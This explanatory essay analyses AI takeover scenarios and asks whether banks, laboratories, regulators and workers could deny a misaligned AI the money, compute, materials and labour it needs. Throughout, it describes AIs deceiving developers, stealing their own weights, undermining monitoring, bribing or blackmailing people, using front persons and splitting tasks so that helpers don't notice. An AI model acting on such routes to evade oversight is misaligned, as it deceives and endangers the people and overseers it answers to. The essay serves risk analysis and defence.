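# Human Help as a Limit on AI Takeover, and What Institutions Can Withhold

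## What AI takeover stories need from people

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Writers who worry about a takeover usually have in mind a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend but need not hate anyone. In *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, training rewards an AI mostly for succeeding at hard tasks and only a little for honesty. The resulting system treats its makers' rules much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, regard something like this as the normal outcome. They write in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*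 that current techniques do not produce AIs that pursue the goals their inventors want. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) lists the difficulty of alignment as one of those questions.

Even if we assume a misaligned AI, it would face a practical difficulty in taking over because it is software. It can write an email or place an order, but somebody else has to pack the box, drive the van and sign for the delivery. Katja Grace put this problem to readers of the web forum LessWrong in 2014, on MIRI's behalf, in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. Grace wrote that any takeover needs some way for an "ethereal resident of a computer somewhere" to gain control of a lot of physical resources.

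A human input is anything a takeover plan needs that people now supply. Five kinds recur in the stories: money, computing power, hardware or materials, physical work, and legal standing, meaning the capacity to sign a contract, own property or hold a bank account.

People can supply these things with different degrees of knowledge. A knowing helper is aware that an AI is pursuing its own ends and helps anyway. An unwitting helper, such as a laboratory technician who fills a stranger's order, does not know whom or what the help serves. Help can also be openly invited, as when an investor funds an AI-run factory. People in this position know they are dealing with an AI, because they have put it in charge of something, and they believe it works for them. They are wrong about the AI's goals, so this is not strictly knowing help, but nobody has hidden the AI's involvement from them.

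### Three plots and their suppliers

Yudkowsky's story is the oldest and shortest of the three, and Grace quoted it as the classic of the genre. In it, an AI learns to design proteins that do particular jobs. It emails an order to online laboratories that make biological material and ship it by courier. Then it finds at least one person on the internet who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled" into receiving the parcel and mixing the contents. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better machines until the AI has its own manufacturing base.

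The plan needs laboratory staff, a courier and one stranger, none of whom has to know what the work is for. Even a blackmailed stranger may not know that the blackmailer is a machine. Yudkowsky doesn't say where the money comes from or whose name is on the laboratory order. Those gaps are forgivable in a five-step story, but they are the points at which a bank or a laboratory would ask questions.

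Yudkowsky and Soares told a much longer story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company named Galvanic trains an AI, Sable, and runs it overnight on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers, who run copies on their own networks. Up to this point, everyone has supplied computing power as part of ordinary business. The copies then begin to coordinate. They steal the file that contains the model and set up a hidden copy on 2,000 GPUs, a hundredth of the original number, which they get through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverting capacity from existing server farms.

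The AI then starts recruiting people. Galvanic releases a smaller version, Sable-mini, to the public, which lets the AI reach almost everybody. Over two months its copies befriend isolated people, scam vulnerable ones, and earn wages as remote freelancers whose employers think they have hired a human. Human proxies front its social media accounts, and an intermediary houses advanced robots in a remote barn. The proxies and the intermediary are front persons, humans who lend a name, identity or signature to a hidden principal. The AI also bribes researchers and funds laboratories abroad. Eventually a pathogen escapes from a virology institute in San Francisco, where a researcher says he was trying to make a cure at his AI's suggestion.

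After the outbreak, the AI hardly needs to trick people into helping it. Sable-mini can design a treatment for each patient, so the world devotes every GPU to running it, and factories start producing humanoid robots to replace the workers who have died. According to SuperSummary, Sable chooses a weapon that lets it decide whom to save, because it still needs human workers to keep the data centres running. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would certainly lose to a superintelligence, but the AI in their story needs people for most of the plot.

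In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the AIs rarely need to hide that they are the ones asking for help. Researchers at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives hears the evidence and votes 6–4 to keep using it, largely because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By mid-2028, Agent-5 completely controls OpenBrain's computing power, and officials accept nearly everything it recommends.

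The United States and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, then create special economic zones where they waive the usual rules and an AI acts as central planner. Wall Street invests trillions. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI come for very high pay and build factories, following instructions that Agent-5 sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Generals put Agent-5 into the armed forces and the arms industry. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, and in 2030, when the robots no longer need human help, the AI kills nearly everybody. AI 2027 explains in its summary that the AI easily gets itself deployed widely because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

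By input, the suppliers in the three stories are as follows.

| Human input | Laboratory order (Yudkowsky) | Sable (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Race ending (AI 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Yudkowsky names no supplier | Employers of remote freelancers and victims of scams (unwitting); theft provides the rest without a helper | Wall Street investors (openly invited) |
| Computing power | Yudkowsky names no supplier; the AI already runs on a computer | Galvanic, its customers and, after the outbreak, owners of GPUs everywhere (openly invited); for the hidden copy, theft and perhaps a blackmail victim (awareness unclear) | OpenBrain, with the committee's approval (openly invited) |
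| Hardware or materials | Online laboratories (unwitting) | Laboratories that take its funding (awareness unclear); later, robot factories (openly invited) | Manufacturers that convert their plants to make robots (openly invited) |
| Legal standing | Nobody, unless the stranger's name on the parcel counts (unwitting) | Proxies and the barn's intermediary, as front persons (awareness unclear) | The American and Chinese governments, which waive rules (openly invited) |
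| Physical work | Laboratory staff, a courier and the stranger (unwitting) | The virology researcher (unwitting); bribed researchers (awareness unclear); surviving workers (openly invited) | Displaced workers who build the factories (openly invited) |

Almost no humans in these stories knowingly help an AI take over. Some of Sable's proxies or bribed researchers may guess what they are working for, but the plot does not depend on it. In AI 2027, only a Chinese AI understands what Agent-5 is doing and still makes a deal with it. A defence that relied on few people being willing to side with a machine against their own species would therefore leave all three plots mostly unchanged.

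These stories are fiction, which limits what they can show. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only their ending and offer the details as illustrations. One reader of Grace's request complained, fairly, that it invited horror stories because it fixed no assumptions about the technology or the AI's motives. Still, these writers take the danger seriously and could have invented anything, and they all gave people a part in the plot.

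Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to this. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. They write that Sable could have improved itself into a superintelligence at the start, and the story could then have jumped from the opening of Chapter 7 to the events of Chapter 9. That would have skipped Chapter 8, which contains the freelancing, the proxies and the bribes. On their account, then, much of the human help is there to make the story easier to believe.

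The plot's reliance on human helpers does not seem to depend on an exotic design for the AI, Sable. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the main changes a video team made when it retold the plot in a 40-minute film with a Sable closer to today's language models. Those changes concern how Sable thinks, remembers and modifies itself, and none of them removes a human helper.

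### Steps that need nobody

The need for human help is easy to overstate, because several important steps in the stories involve no helper. Sable steals its own model file, takes cryptocurrency and diverts computing capacity. In a passage that AI in Context quotes from the book, Sable's copies break into Galvanic and overwrite the version that the company is about to release. Victims of fraud and theft are not suppliers who could have said no. Stopping theft takes security, and Kraus objects to the plot on this point, arguing that Sable might struggle to steal a copy of itself if AI companies tightened their practices, and might struggle to start a pandemic if biological laboratories did the same.

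An AI can steal money or idle computing power over a network, but it can't get a building crew that way. In all three stories, people do the physical work until the AI has machines to do it. One reader who replied to Grace suggested a way around this, in which an AI spreads from computer to computer and ends up operating factory robots. Another argued that wrecking machinery remotely, as the Stuxnet malware reportedly did to a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, falls far short of making it do something useful.

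In AI 2027, Agent-4 designs its successor and undermines the monitoring without any human accomplice. It stays in its data centre because it gains more by winning trust there than by breaking out. But it does all this on computers that OpenBrain has decided to leave running. At the end of 2027 in the story, people could probably still "pull the plug", so Agent-5 avoids an open coup. Both AIs therefore need people's continued permission to run, which is a human input even if nobody thinks of it as help.

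Each plot ends with machines that no longer need people, whether molecular factories or a robot economy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate how far off "self-sufficient AI" is, meaning AI systems that could keep growing their own population if every human died. Any power people have to refuse lasts only until that stage. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that trade with humans brings it nearer. They estimate that a fully autonomous zone economy would double in about a year, and say that one able to buy from the human economy would double faster.

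### Gatekeepers, substitutes and checks

A gatekeeper is a person or firm that can refuse to supply a human input. Examples are the laboratory that receives the emailed order and OpenBrain's committee, where two changed votes would have taken Agent-4 out of use.

Most gatekeepers are not the only source of what they control, which makes substitution possible: after a refusal, an AI can get the input from another supplier or by another method. Yudkowsky's laboratory story relies on substitution briefly, when it mentions that many laboratories offer the service, and the Sable story relies on it throughout. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that at many points the AI tries several tactics, one of them works, and it does not matter which. Sable's approach to biological laboratories is typical. It bribes researchers, pays for work abroad and promotes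 laboratory automation at the same time.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95 out of every 100 laboratories would refuse a suspicious order, and that an AI can approach 50 of them. If each decides independently, the chance that all 50 refuse is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Laboratories that warned one another after the first odd request would do far better, and each request also risks attracting attention.

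A single refusal matters most at a chokepoint, an input with so few suppliers that no other source remains if they refuse. Advanced chips are close to being one. In AI 2027, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC supplies more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. A single refusal to open a parcel for money matters very little, because many other people would do it.

Gatekeepers also differ in what they will refuse to do on principle. One of Grace's readers imagined an AI that runs a successful company, and another doubted that it would control the firm. The second reader wrote that a chief executive can negotiate a merger but cannot hire a group of scientists and tell them to mass-produce nerve gas. A refusal norm is the shared expectation within a profession or firm that its members will turn down certain requests. It can work even when the person giving the order has the formal right to give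 it.

But a supplier can only refuse what it recognises, so know-your-customer (KYC) checks give it a duty to establish who a customer is, and often what the purchase is for. A bank opening a personal account typically asks for a name, date of birth, address and an official identity document or number. For a company, it usually asks which people own and control the company and what business the account will serve. A seller of sensitive goods may also ask who will ultimately use them, and where.

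Know-your-customer (KYC) checks suit the laboratory story best, because the technician would otherwise have no reason to be suspicious. They are harder to carry out when an AI uses a front person, because the customer on the form is a real person and the supplier has to find out who that customer is acting for. KYC checks do nothing when the AI's help is openly invited. In AI 2027, the governments know that an AI is planning the factories and have waived the rules for it.

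### The question in dispute

Views differ on how far banks, suppliers, professions and ordinary workers could deny an AI the human inputs that a takeover needs, and how far the AI could get them anyway. One view is that institutions can stop a takeover because it must meet several demanding conditions at once, and people can keep control of enough of them. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, list four such conditions. The opposing view, which Holden Karnofsky has argued and Mowshowitz shares, is that a sufficiently capable AI would obtain help whatever institutions did, if only by paying for it. A third view is that few people will refuse, and most will hand over the inputs openly for their own reasons. Mowshowitz also leans towards this view, and expects that AIs will probably get control of everything straight away, with "almost no safeguards".

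## The view that institutions can deny an AI the help it needs

The hope that institutions could stop an AI takeover rests on the claim that a takeover is a difficult project with many parts. Some of the best support for that claim comes from *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. In it, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being, an even more extreme project than a takeover.

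### RAND's search for an extinction plan

Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Then they looked for a counterexample. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A disaster that left a few thousand people alive didn't count, since that many could eventually revive the species.

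The team examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering to deliberately overheat the planet. Nuclear weapons turned out to be the weakest of these threats. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach everybody. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

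Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the researchers thought that a combination of pathogens could probably get close to 100 per cent. The AI's main difficulty would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off, after most of the people who run power stations and data centres had died. According to extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and said it "cannot rule out the possibility".

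Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this a "true extinction threat" but finds it unclear how an AI would help bring it about. An AI would have to direct chemical production on a huge scale and hide its purpose from international monitors.

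Vermeer's overall judgement is that each scenario would be "immensely challenging" to carry out and that none could happen by accident. The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its project would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
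- the ability to keep running without humans to maintain it

An AI that relies on people to move and repair things would lose that support by killing them. According to the report, an AI would need either human assistance or generally capable robots to act in the physical world, so without such robots it could not kill everyone and keep operating.

Vermeer does not treat the four requirements as a guarantee of safety. He writes that someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four, "perhaps even unintentionally", and that developers have already observed AI with a capacity for scheming and deception. The report also accepts that an attacker could combine several methods, so no single method would have to reach everybody.

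A bigger problem with using the study as evidence about takeover is that extinction is a much harder goal. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could gain control without killing most people, and could hire those it needed. An AI could also put off the problem of maintenance by keeping survivors at work, as Sable does. It would still need some things on RAND's list, namely command of physical systems and people who would help without discovering or stopping its plan. But RAND's description "immensely challenging" doesn't extend to a takeover that leaves people alive, because the team never assessed one.

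### Why capability is not yet power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a more general reason to think that an AI could not get these things just by being clever. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". An AI might know more chemistry than anyone alive and still have no power over a chemical plant if nobody connects it to the controls or follows its orders.

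Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely. They think this could lead to a loss of control in two steps: more capable systems acquire more power, and then they act against human interests. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which means giving the AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment can be relied on to prevent a loss of control, and want to stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

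Narayanan and Kapoor want the defences outside the model because harm usually depends on context. In their example, a criminal uses an AI to write a persuasive email as part of a fraud. The AI cannot tell whether the email is for fraud or marketing, because it cannot see the plan that makes the email harmful. An email filter, a secure browser or a trained employee can still stop the attack. They think the same defences would help against a misaligned AI, and they count financial controls and safety regulations among the layers of protection.

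This suggests that gatekeepers don't always have to know what they are dealing with. A company that requires two directors to approve a large payment will hinder a thief, a dishonest accountant or an AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several similar controls from computer security and engineering, such as giving each system only the access its task requires and using circuit breakers to halt operations at a preset limit. A laboratory technician is in a weaker position, because they have to decide whether an order looks suspicious.

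Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations hand over important decisions gradually. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. One objection is that a deceptive AI would behave well until it was running the factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AIs to help detect it. That may be right, but it puts part of the burden back on developers, since a bank or a supplier can't look inside the model.

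Regulators have already withheld something an AI company needed. The self-driving car company Cruise, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as more aggressive than its rival Waymo, lost its licence, and they think this was a big part of why it fell behind. But they contrast cars with social media, where regulators have been slow to act and researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause. Regulators can respond to a car crash because it is visible and can be traced to a product. An AI that was quietly gathering resources would leave them much less evidence to act on.

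Two limits of the essay are important here. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, although armies control many of the physical systems that would be most useful in a takeover. They also assume that AI will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. In particular, they predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They note that existing tests of persuasion involve only small sacrifices, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity. Even if the prediction is correct, it does not cover a courier who delivers a parcel for a fair price, because he is acting in his own interest as far as he knows.

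*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, restates its authors' position. It argues that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model still needs a bank to open an account for it. A footnote concedes that the "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same in turn.

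### From several inputs to a lower chance of success

Work by RAND's team and by Narayanan and Kapoor supplies most of the case for withholding human help, though neither group makes the whole case. A takeover plan needs several kinds of help from people, and gatekeepers control each kind. When gatekeepers refuse a request or report it, they delay the plan and give other people warning. This lowers the AI's chance of success, and an AI that expects to fail has less reason to try.

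The claim that a plan needs several inputs is most convincing when the AI is only moderately superhuman. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and adds that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems. The first AIs able to cause a loss of control would presumably still have to rent computers and pay builders. A far more capable AI might find a plan that needs very few inputs, like the one in Yudkowsky's laboratory story.

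An AI that needs several kinds of help may also be able to get them all from one institution. A government that adopts an AI as its planner can provide money, land, legal authority and workers in one decision. That AI would face far fewer independent opportunities to be refused than one that had to approach a bank, a landlord and a recruitment agency separately.

The claim that gatekeepers control the inputs is sensitive to gaps in that control. Defenders don't need to guard every input, because a plan fails if the AI can't get one that it depends on. But the AI can substitute one source for another, so defenders must close every route to that input. The AI can also choose between plans, so defenders must block at least one essential input in every plan it could carry out.

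Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about risk analysis in general. They break a catastrophe into a chain of events and ask what barrier might interrupt each link. Blocking an essential link reduces the risk from that chain, they write, but analysts must also check for alternative routes and shared weaknesses before drawing conclusions about the overall risk. RAND's study is open to this criticism because it examined three methods of extinction, and an AI might use a fourth.

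Kapoor and Narayanan recommend many defences in different places. Their May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, is about human attackers who misuse AI. A biological attack takes materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, so governments can improve the screening of synthetic biology orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this to restricting the most capable models, an approach they call brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could undo it.

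They describe governments' record on such measures as "underwhelming" and say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from cyberattacks. They also admit that their argument about AI spreading slowly through the economy doesn't apply to attackers, who don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. It wouldn't apply to an AI acting for itself either. So the institutional view is partly a proposal, and its success depends on work that governments have mostly not done.

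Delay and warning depend even more on what people know and do. If a supplier refuses an order but tells nobody, the AI can just try another supplier. If the supplier does report the order, someone has to connect that report with other reports and be willing to act. OpenBrain's fictional committee was warned but carried on because it feared a rival, and real companies and governments have the same fear.

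Larger plans are easier for people to notice. Making hundreds of megatons of an unusual gas would require factories, raw materials and a great many workers, which would be much harder to explain than a small parcel. Institutions therefore have a better chance of stopping plans that need an industrial base than those that begin with a few ordinary purchases.

### How a lower chance of success could deter an AI

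Even if refusals could not defeat a determined AI, they might protect people by deterring it from attempting a takeover. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose work on power-seeking Sienicki and Sienicki cite, has developed a framework for analyzing that decision. He assumes that the AI decides rationally and has a fairly accurate idea of its chances. Whether it attempts a takeover then depends on five things: how much it wants what a takeover would bring, how much it dislikes the actions required, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how good its best peaceful alternative is.

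A simple inequality shows how these interact. Let S be the value that the AI places on a successful takeover and F the value it places on a failed one, in both cases after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the methods. Let B be the value of its best peaceful alternative and p its chance of success. If S is greater than F, the AI gains by trying only when

p × S + (1 − p) × F > B, or equivalently p > (B − F) / (S − F).

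Suppose that S is 100, F is 0 and B is 40. The AI will then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 40 per cent. If banks, suppliers and regulators cut that chance from 60 per cent to 30, it will choose the peaceful alternative. But if the AI expects its developers to delete it soon, B might be only 2. A 30 per cent chance is then far more than it needs, so the same precautions don't deter it. How well gatekeepers deter an AI therefore depends partly on how its developers treat it and what it wants.

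Carlsmith argues that the classic case for worrying about AI assumes a takeover attempt would almost certainly succeed. If an AI can take over easily and in many different ways, the risk of failure hardly matters, and even a mild desire for what power would bring may be enough to motivate an attempt. When success is uncertain, the AI's other motives matter more. This is why the argument that institutions can deny an AI help works best for moderately superhuman systems. Carlsmith accepts that we may ultimately have to worry about extremely powerful AIs, but thinks the incentives of the weaker ones that come first matter too.

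Closing off routes can also make imperfect training more useful. Developers might give an AI some reluctance to lie or to hack computers without making it fully trustworthy. With a hundred routes to power, it can probably find one that avoids both, but its reluctance gets in the way if the only routes left involve deceiving a bank or breaking into a data centre. Delay similarly deters an AI that cares only about the near future. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes, which gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer. Likewise, an AI that cares only about this year's profits has no use for a plan that gatekeepers have stretched from one year to five.

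Deterrence won't stop an AI that overestimates its chances of taking over, and that AI could do great damage before it fails. Deterrence also has to work on every sufficiently capable AI, including the most reckless, and several of them might join forces. Carlsmith is more optimistic about preventing a single AI from gaining overwhelming power than about preventing a group of AIs with different values from coordinating to take it.

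An AI can also respond to poor odds by waiting, as Agent-5 does in AI 2027. Carlsmith hopes that people would use this time, with help from weaker AIs, to improve alignment research, cybersecurity and perhaps cooperation between governments. But the waiting AI could use the same time to win the trust of people who would otherwise refuse to help it.

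## The view that an AI could obtain help despite institutions

Refusals protect people only if an AI can't find someone else to ask, and Holden Karnofsky thinks it usually could. In a 2022 essay, he argued that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if they weren't much cleverer than people. He assumed that the AIs wanted to do this and were coordinating with each other, and left aside why they would want to.

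### A hostile population on the internet

Karnofsky starts from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has just trained a human-level AI has enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies. He assumes that training takes about 10^30 operations and that running each copy takes 10^14 operations per second, figures he chose from a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to suit an AI built around 2036. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so the developer could run some 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces.

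The result is sensitive to both guesses. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, and changing only that figure to hers would leave 30 million copies. He says that using her central figures throughout would strengthen his point but also put the date further off. Even 30 million skilled workers who never sleep would be formidable, and he expects their number to grow, since they could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

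He compares these AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we ought to worry about such people even though they could not touch anything on Earth. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks software is harmless because it has no body. But the AIs would be running on servers that belong to us, while the people in the comparison would have their own planet and power stations, and nobody here could switch them off.

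Karnofsky accepts that this makes things harder for the AIs, but says they would try to set up an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and build equipment without fear of shutdown. They might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment after the takeover, and these allies would rent the servers and buy the land. Because a person would officially own the property, the authorities might not realise what it was for. Some of these allies would know they were helping AIs, and such people hardly appear in the best-known takeover stories. The AIs might also make a deal with a government, or stay on a company's servers while pretending to work for it. Karnofsky doesn't choose between these routes because his argument holds if any one of them works.

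He doesn't think running very few AIs would solve the problem. A lot of computing power would then be for sale, with few AIs competing for it, so a single escaped AI with a handful of allies could start multiplying.

All this depends on the AIs being able to earn money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, at first doubted that they could. METR (2024) then concluded that even fairly weak AI agents could find significant revenue, and that no decisive barrier seemed to stop rogue agents from multiplying to the equivalent of thousands or millions of people. In METR's example, agents that captured 5 per cent of the market in business email scams would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This shows how much a successful fraudster could make, but the 5 per cent is an assumption. The AIs would also need accounts to keep and spend the money, so they would still depend on banks.

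### Why help might be cheap

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) lists four ways a misaligned AI might get people to work for it: payment, promises, persuasion and coercion. It might get money by stealing, investing, selling goods and services, or influencing people who are already rich. It might also lobby for weaker regulation or stir up mistrust of the institutions that enforce the rules, which he compares to Russia's intervention in the 2016 American election. An AI that could weaken regulation would have less need to deceive a gatekeeper, because it could change what the gatekeeper was required to check.

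Carlsmith included the list partly to show how much could go wrong for the AI. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers doesn't necessarily outperform the best organisations, especially ones with AIs of their own. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent. So he takes the danger seriously but doesn't think an AI that seeks power will probably get it.

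Help may be easy for an AI to get because it needs few helpers compared with the number of people it could ask. Unlike a political party, which needs millions of votes, an AI that wants a building needs only one landlord, so it can succeed even if 999 in a thousand refuse. This applies only to inputs that many people can supply, which excludes chokepoints such as advanced chips. To assess any given plan, we would therefore need to know how many people could do each job and how many of those jobs have no substitute.

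An AI could also make many requests at once and learn from the refusals. Carlsmith points out that copies of an AI may share information much better than groups of people do, so all of them could use one copy's refusal to improve their next requests. MIRI's *The Problem* compares a capable AI to Stockfish, a chess program that changes its plan as soon as an opponent blocks it. MIRI expects smarter-than-human AIs to treat human interference like any other obstacle. But Stockfish starts each game with as many pieces as its opponent, and even a perfect player can't win with only a king. Suppliers can also learn if they warn one another, but whether they do is another factual question.

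Splitting up the work is probably the most important of these ideas. If an AI divides a plan into small enough tasks, each helper may see only an ordinary errand. A person asked to photograph a building can't see what the work is for, just as the AI that writes the email in Narayanan and Kapoor's example can't. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, an AI agent that hires someone gains that person's abilities, including driving, lifting and entering buildings. AI agents already advertise such jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers 303 listings from one marketplace.

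Splitting a plan into small tasks won't always hide it, though, because some tasks look alarming however small they are, and someone or something eventually has to put the pieces together. An AI could buy the parts of a factory from a hundred firms, but people could still see the finished factory. The argument therefore depends on how much of a takeover plan consists of tasks that look innocent both separately and together.

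Finally, criminals and hostile states already get people to carry parcels, open accounts and hand over documents despite police and banks. An AI with the skills of a good fraudster could presumably do the same. I think this is a convincing argument that an AI could get some help, but a less convincing one that it could get enough to take over. No criminal gang has come close to taking over the world, and hostile states already have territory and armies when they start recruiting spies.

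Yudkowsky and Soares give the real example of Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), it asked its audience for money to hire a server and now holds more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. Its donors had no reason to think they were supplying anything dangerous, so the case is little evidence of what happens when an AI asks for something a supplier would question.

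Yudkowsky and Soares's case doesn't depend on any particular route. They distinguish "hard calls", such as which strategy an AI would use, from "easy calls", such as who would win. In *Resources for Part II*, on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they accept that any detailed story becomes improbable after a few choices, but say that many paths lead to the same outcome. They think even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would beat us, because it could copy itself and work much faster.

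Critics disagree about how well the book supports this. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book's strongest claim is that a superintelligence could kill us, but that other assumptions go undefended. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book offers vague theory and parables instead of evidence. On the narrower question of human help, the "many paths" may share a bottleneck. An AI with a hundred plans has much less freedom if they all require advanced chips than if they have nothing in common.

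### Taking control first and giving orders later

In its reply to RAND, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI could gain control of people before trying to kill them all. It says conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, because they only have to break people's ability or will to resist. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, roughly 0.01 per cent, and led the country to surrender. An AI that had gained control in this way could order people to do whatever else it wanted, and could take as long as it liked.

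This is a strong objection to two of RAND's four requirements, avoiding detection and running without human maintenance. An AI that rules does not need to hide, and it can keep people working until it has machines to replace them.

However, the reply does not fully explain how an AI would gain control, because it assumes the AI already has much of the help it would need. The Dutch surrendered to an army that already had pilots, mechanics, munitions workers and a government to pay them. An AI would need some equivalent before anyone had a reason to surrender to it, and soldiers, police or robots to enforce its orders afterwards.

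The Observatory suggests how an AI might get that far. It could hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people with the proceeds, or manipulate the media so that people didn't resist. The Observatory admits that these steps are speculative, and they are the ones that need evidence. Still, its reply shows that an AI might not need many willing helpers. If it won over one government or armed group, that government or group could force many more people to work.

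### Exposure, inexperience and rival AIs

Asking a lot of people is risky, because any of them might raise the alarm. Suppose that an AI approaches people one at a time. Each agrees to help with probability h, raises an alarm that ends the plan with probability r, and otherwise refuses and says nothing. The AI's chance of finding a helper before it sets off the alarm is h / (h + r). If it needs k helpers and the requests are independent, its chance of finding them all is

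[h / (h + r)]^k

People who refuse quietly do not appear in this formula, because they only slow the AI down. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 5 per cent of people would help and 1 per cent would raise an effective alarm. An AI that needs one helper then has an 83 per cent chance of success, but an AI that needs ten has only a 16 per cent chance. If it can make the ten tasks so ordinary that half of people accept and only one in a thousand raises an alarm, its chance rises to 98 per cent. The AI's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether splitting the work makes people less suspicious, and whether anyone acts on the suspicions that remain.

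Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but thinks people might not stop a takeover in time. He says that in civil wars and revolutions, people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning. That could also help the defenders, since almost everybody would have a reason to resist. He adds that even after people discovered an AI headquarters, they might not understand how dangerous it was, or might hesitate to attack it.

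Carlsmith also warns against relying on warning signs. Developers might correct the behaviour they caught without correcting the AI's goals, and some would keep using dangerous systems for profit or advantage. He compares this with climate change, which governments still haven't solved even though scientists first calculated the effect in 1896. But he also notes that accidents led countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have mostly refused to clone human beings. He thinks similar reactions to AI failures could well be enough to prevent a catastrophe. An AI caught hiring people under a false name would also be much easier to blame than a gradual rise in temperature.

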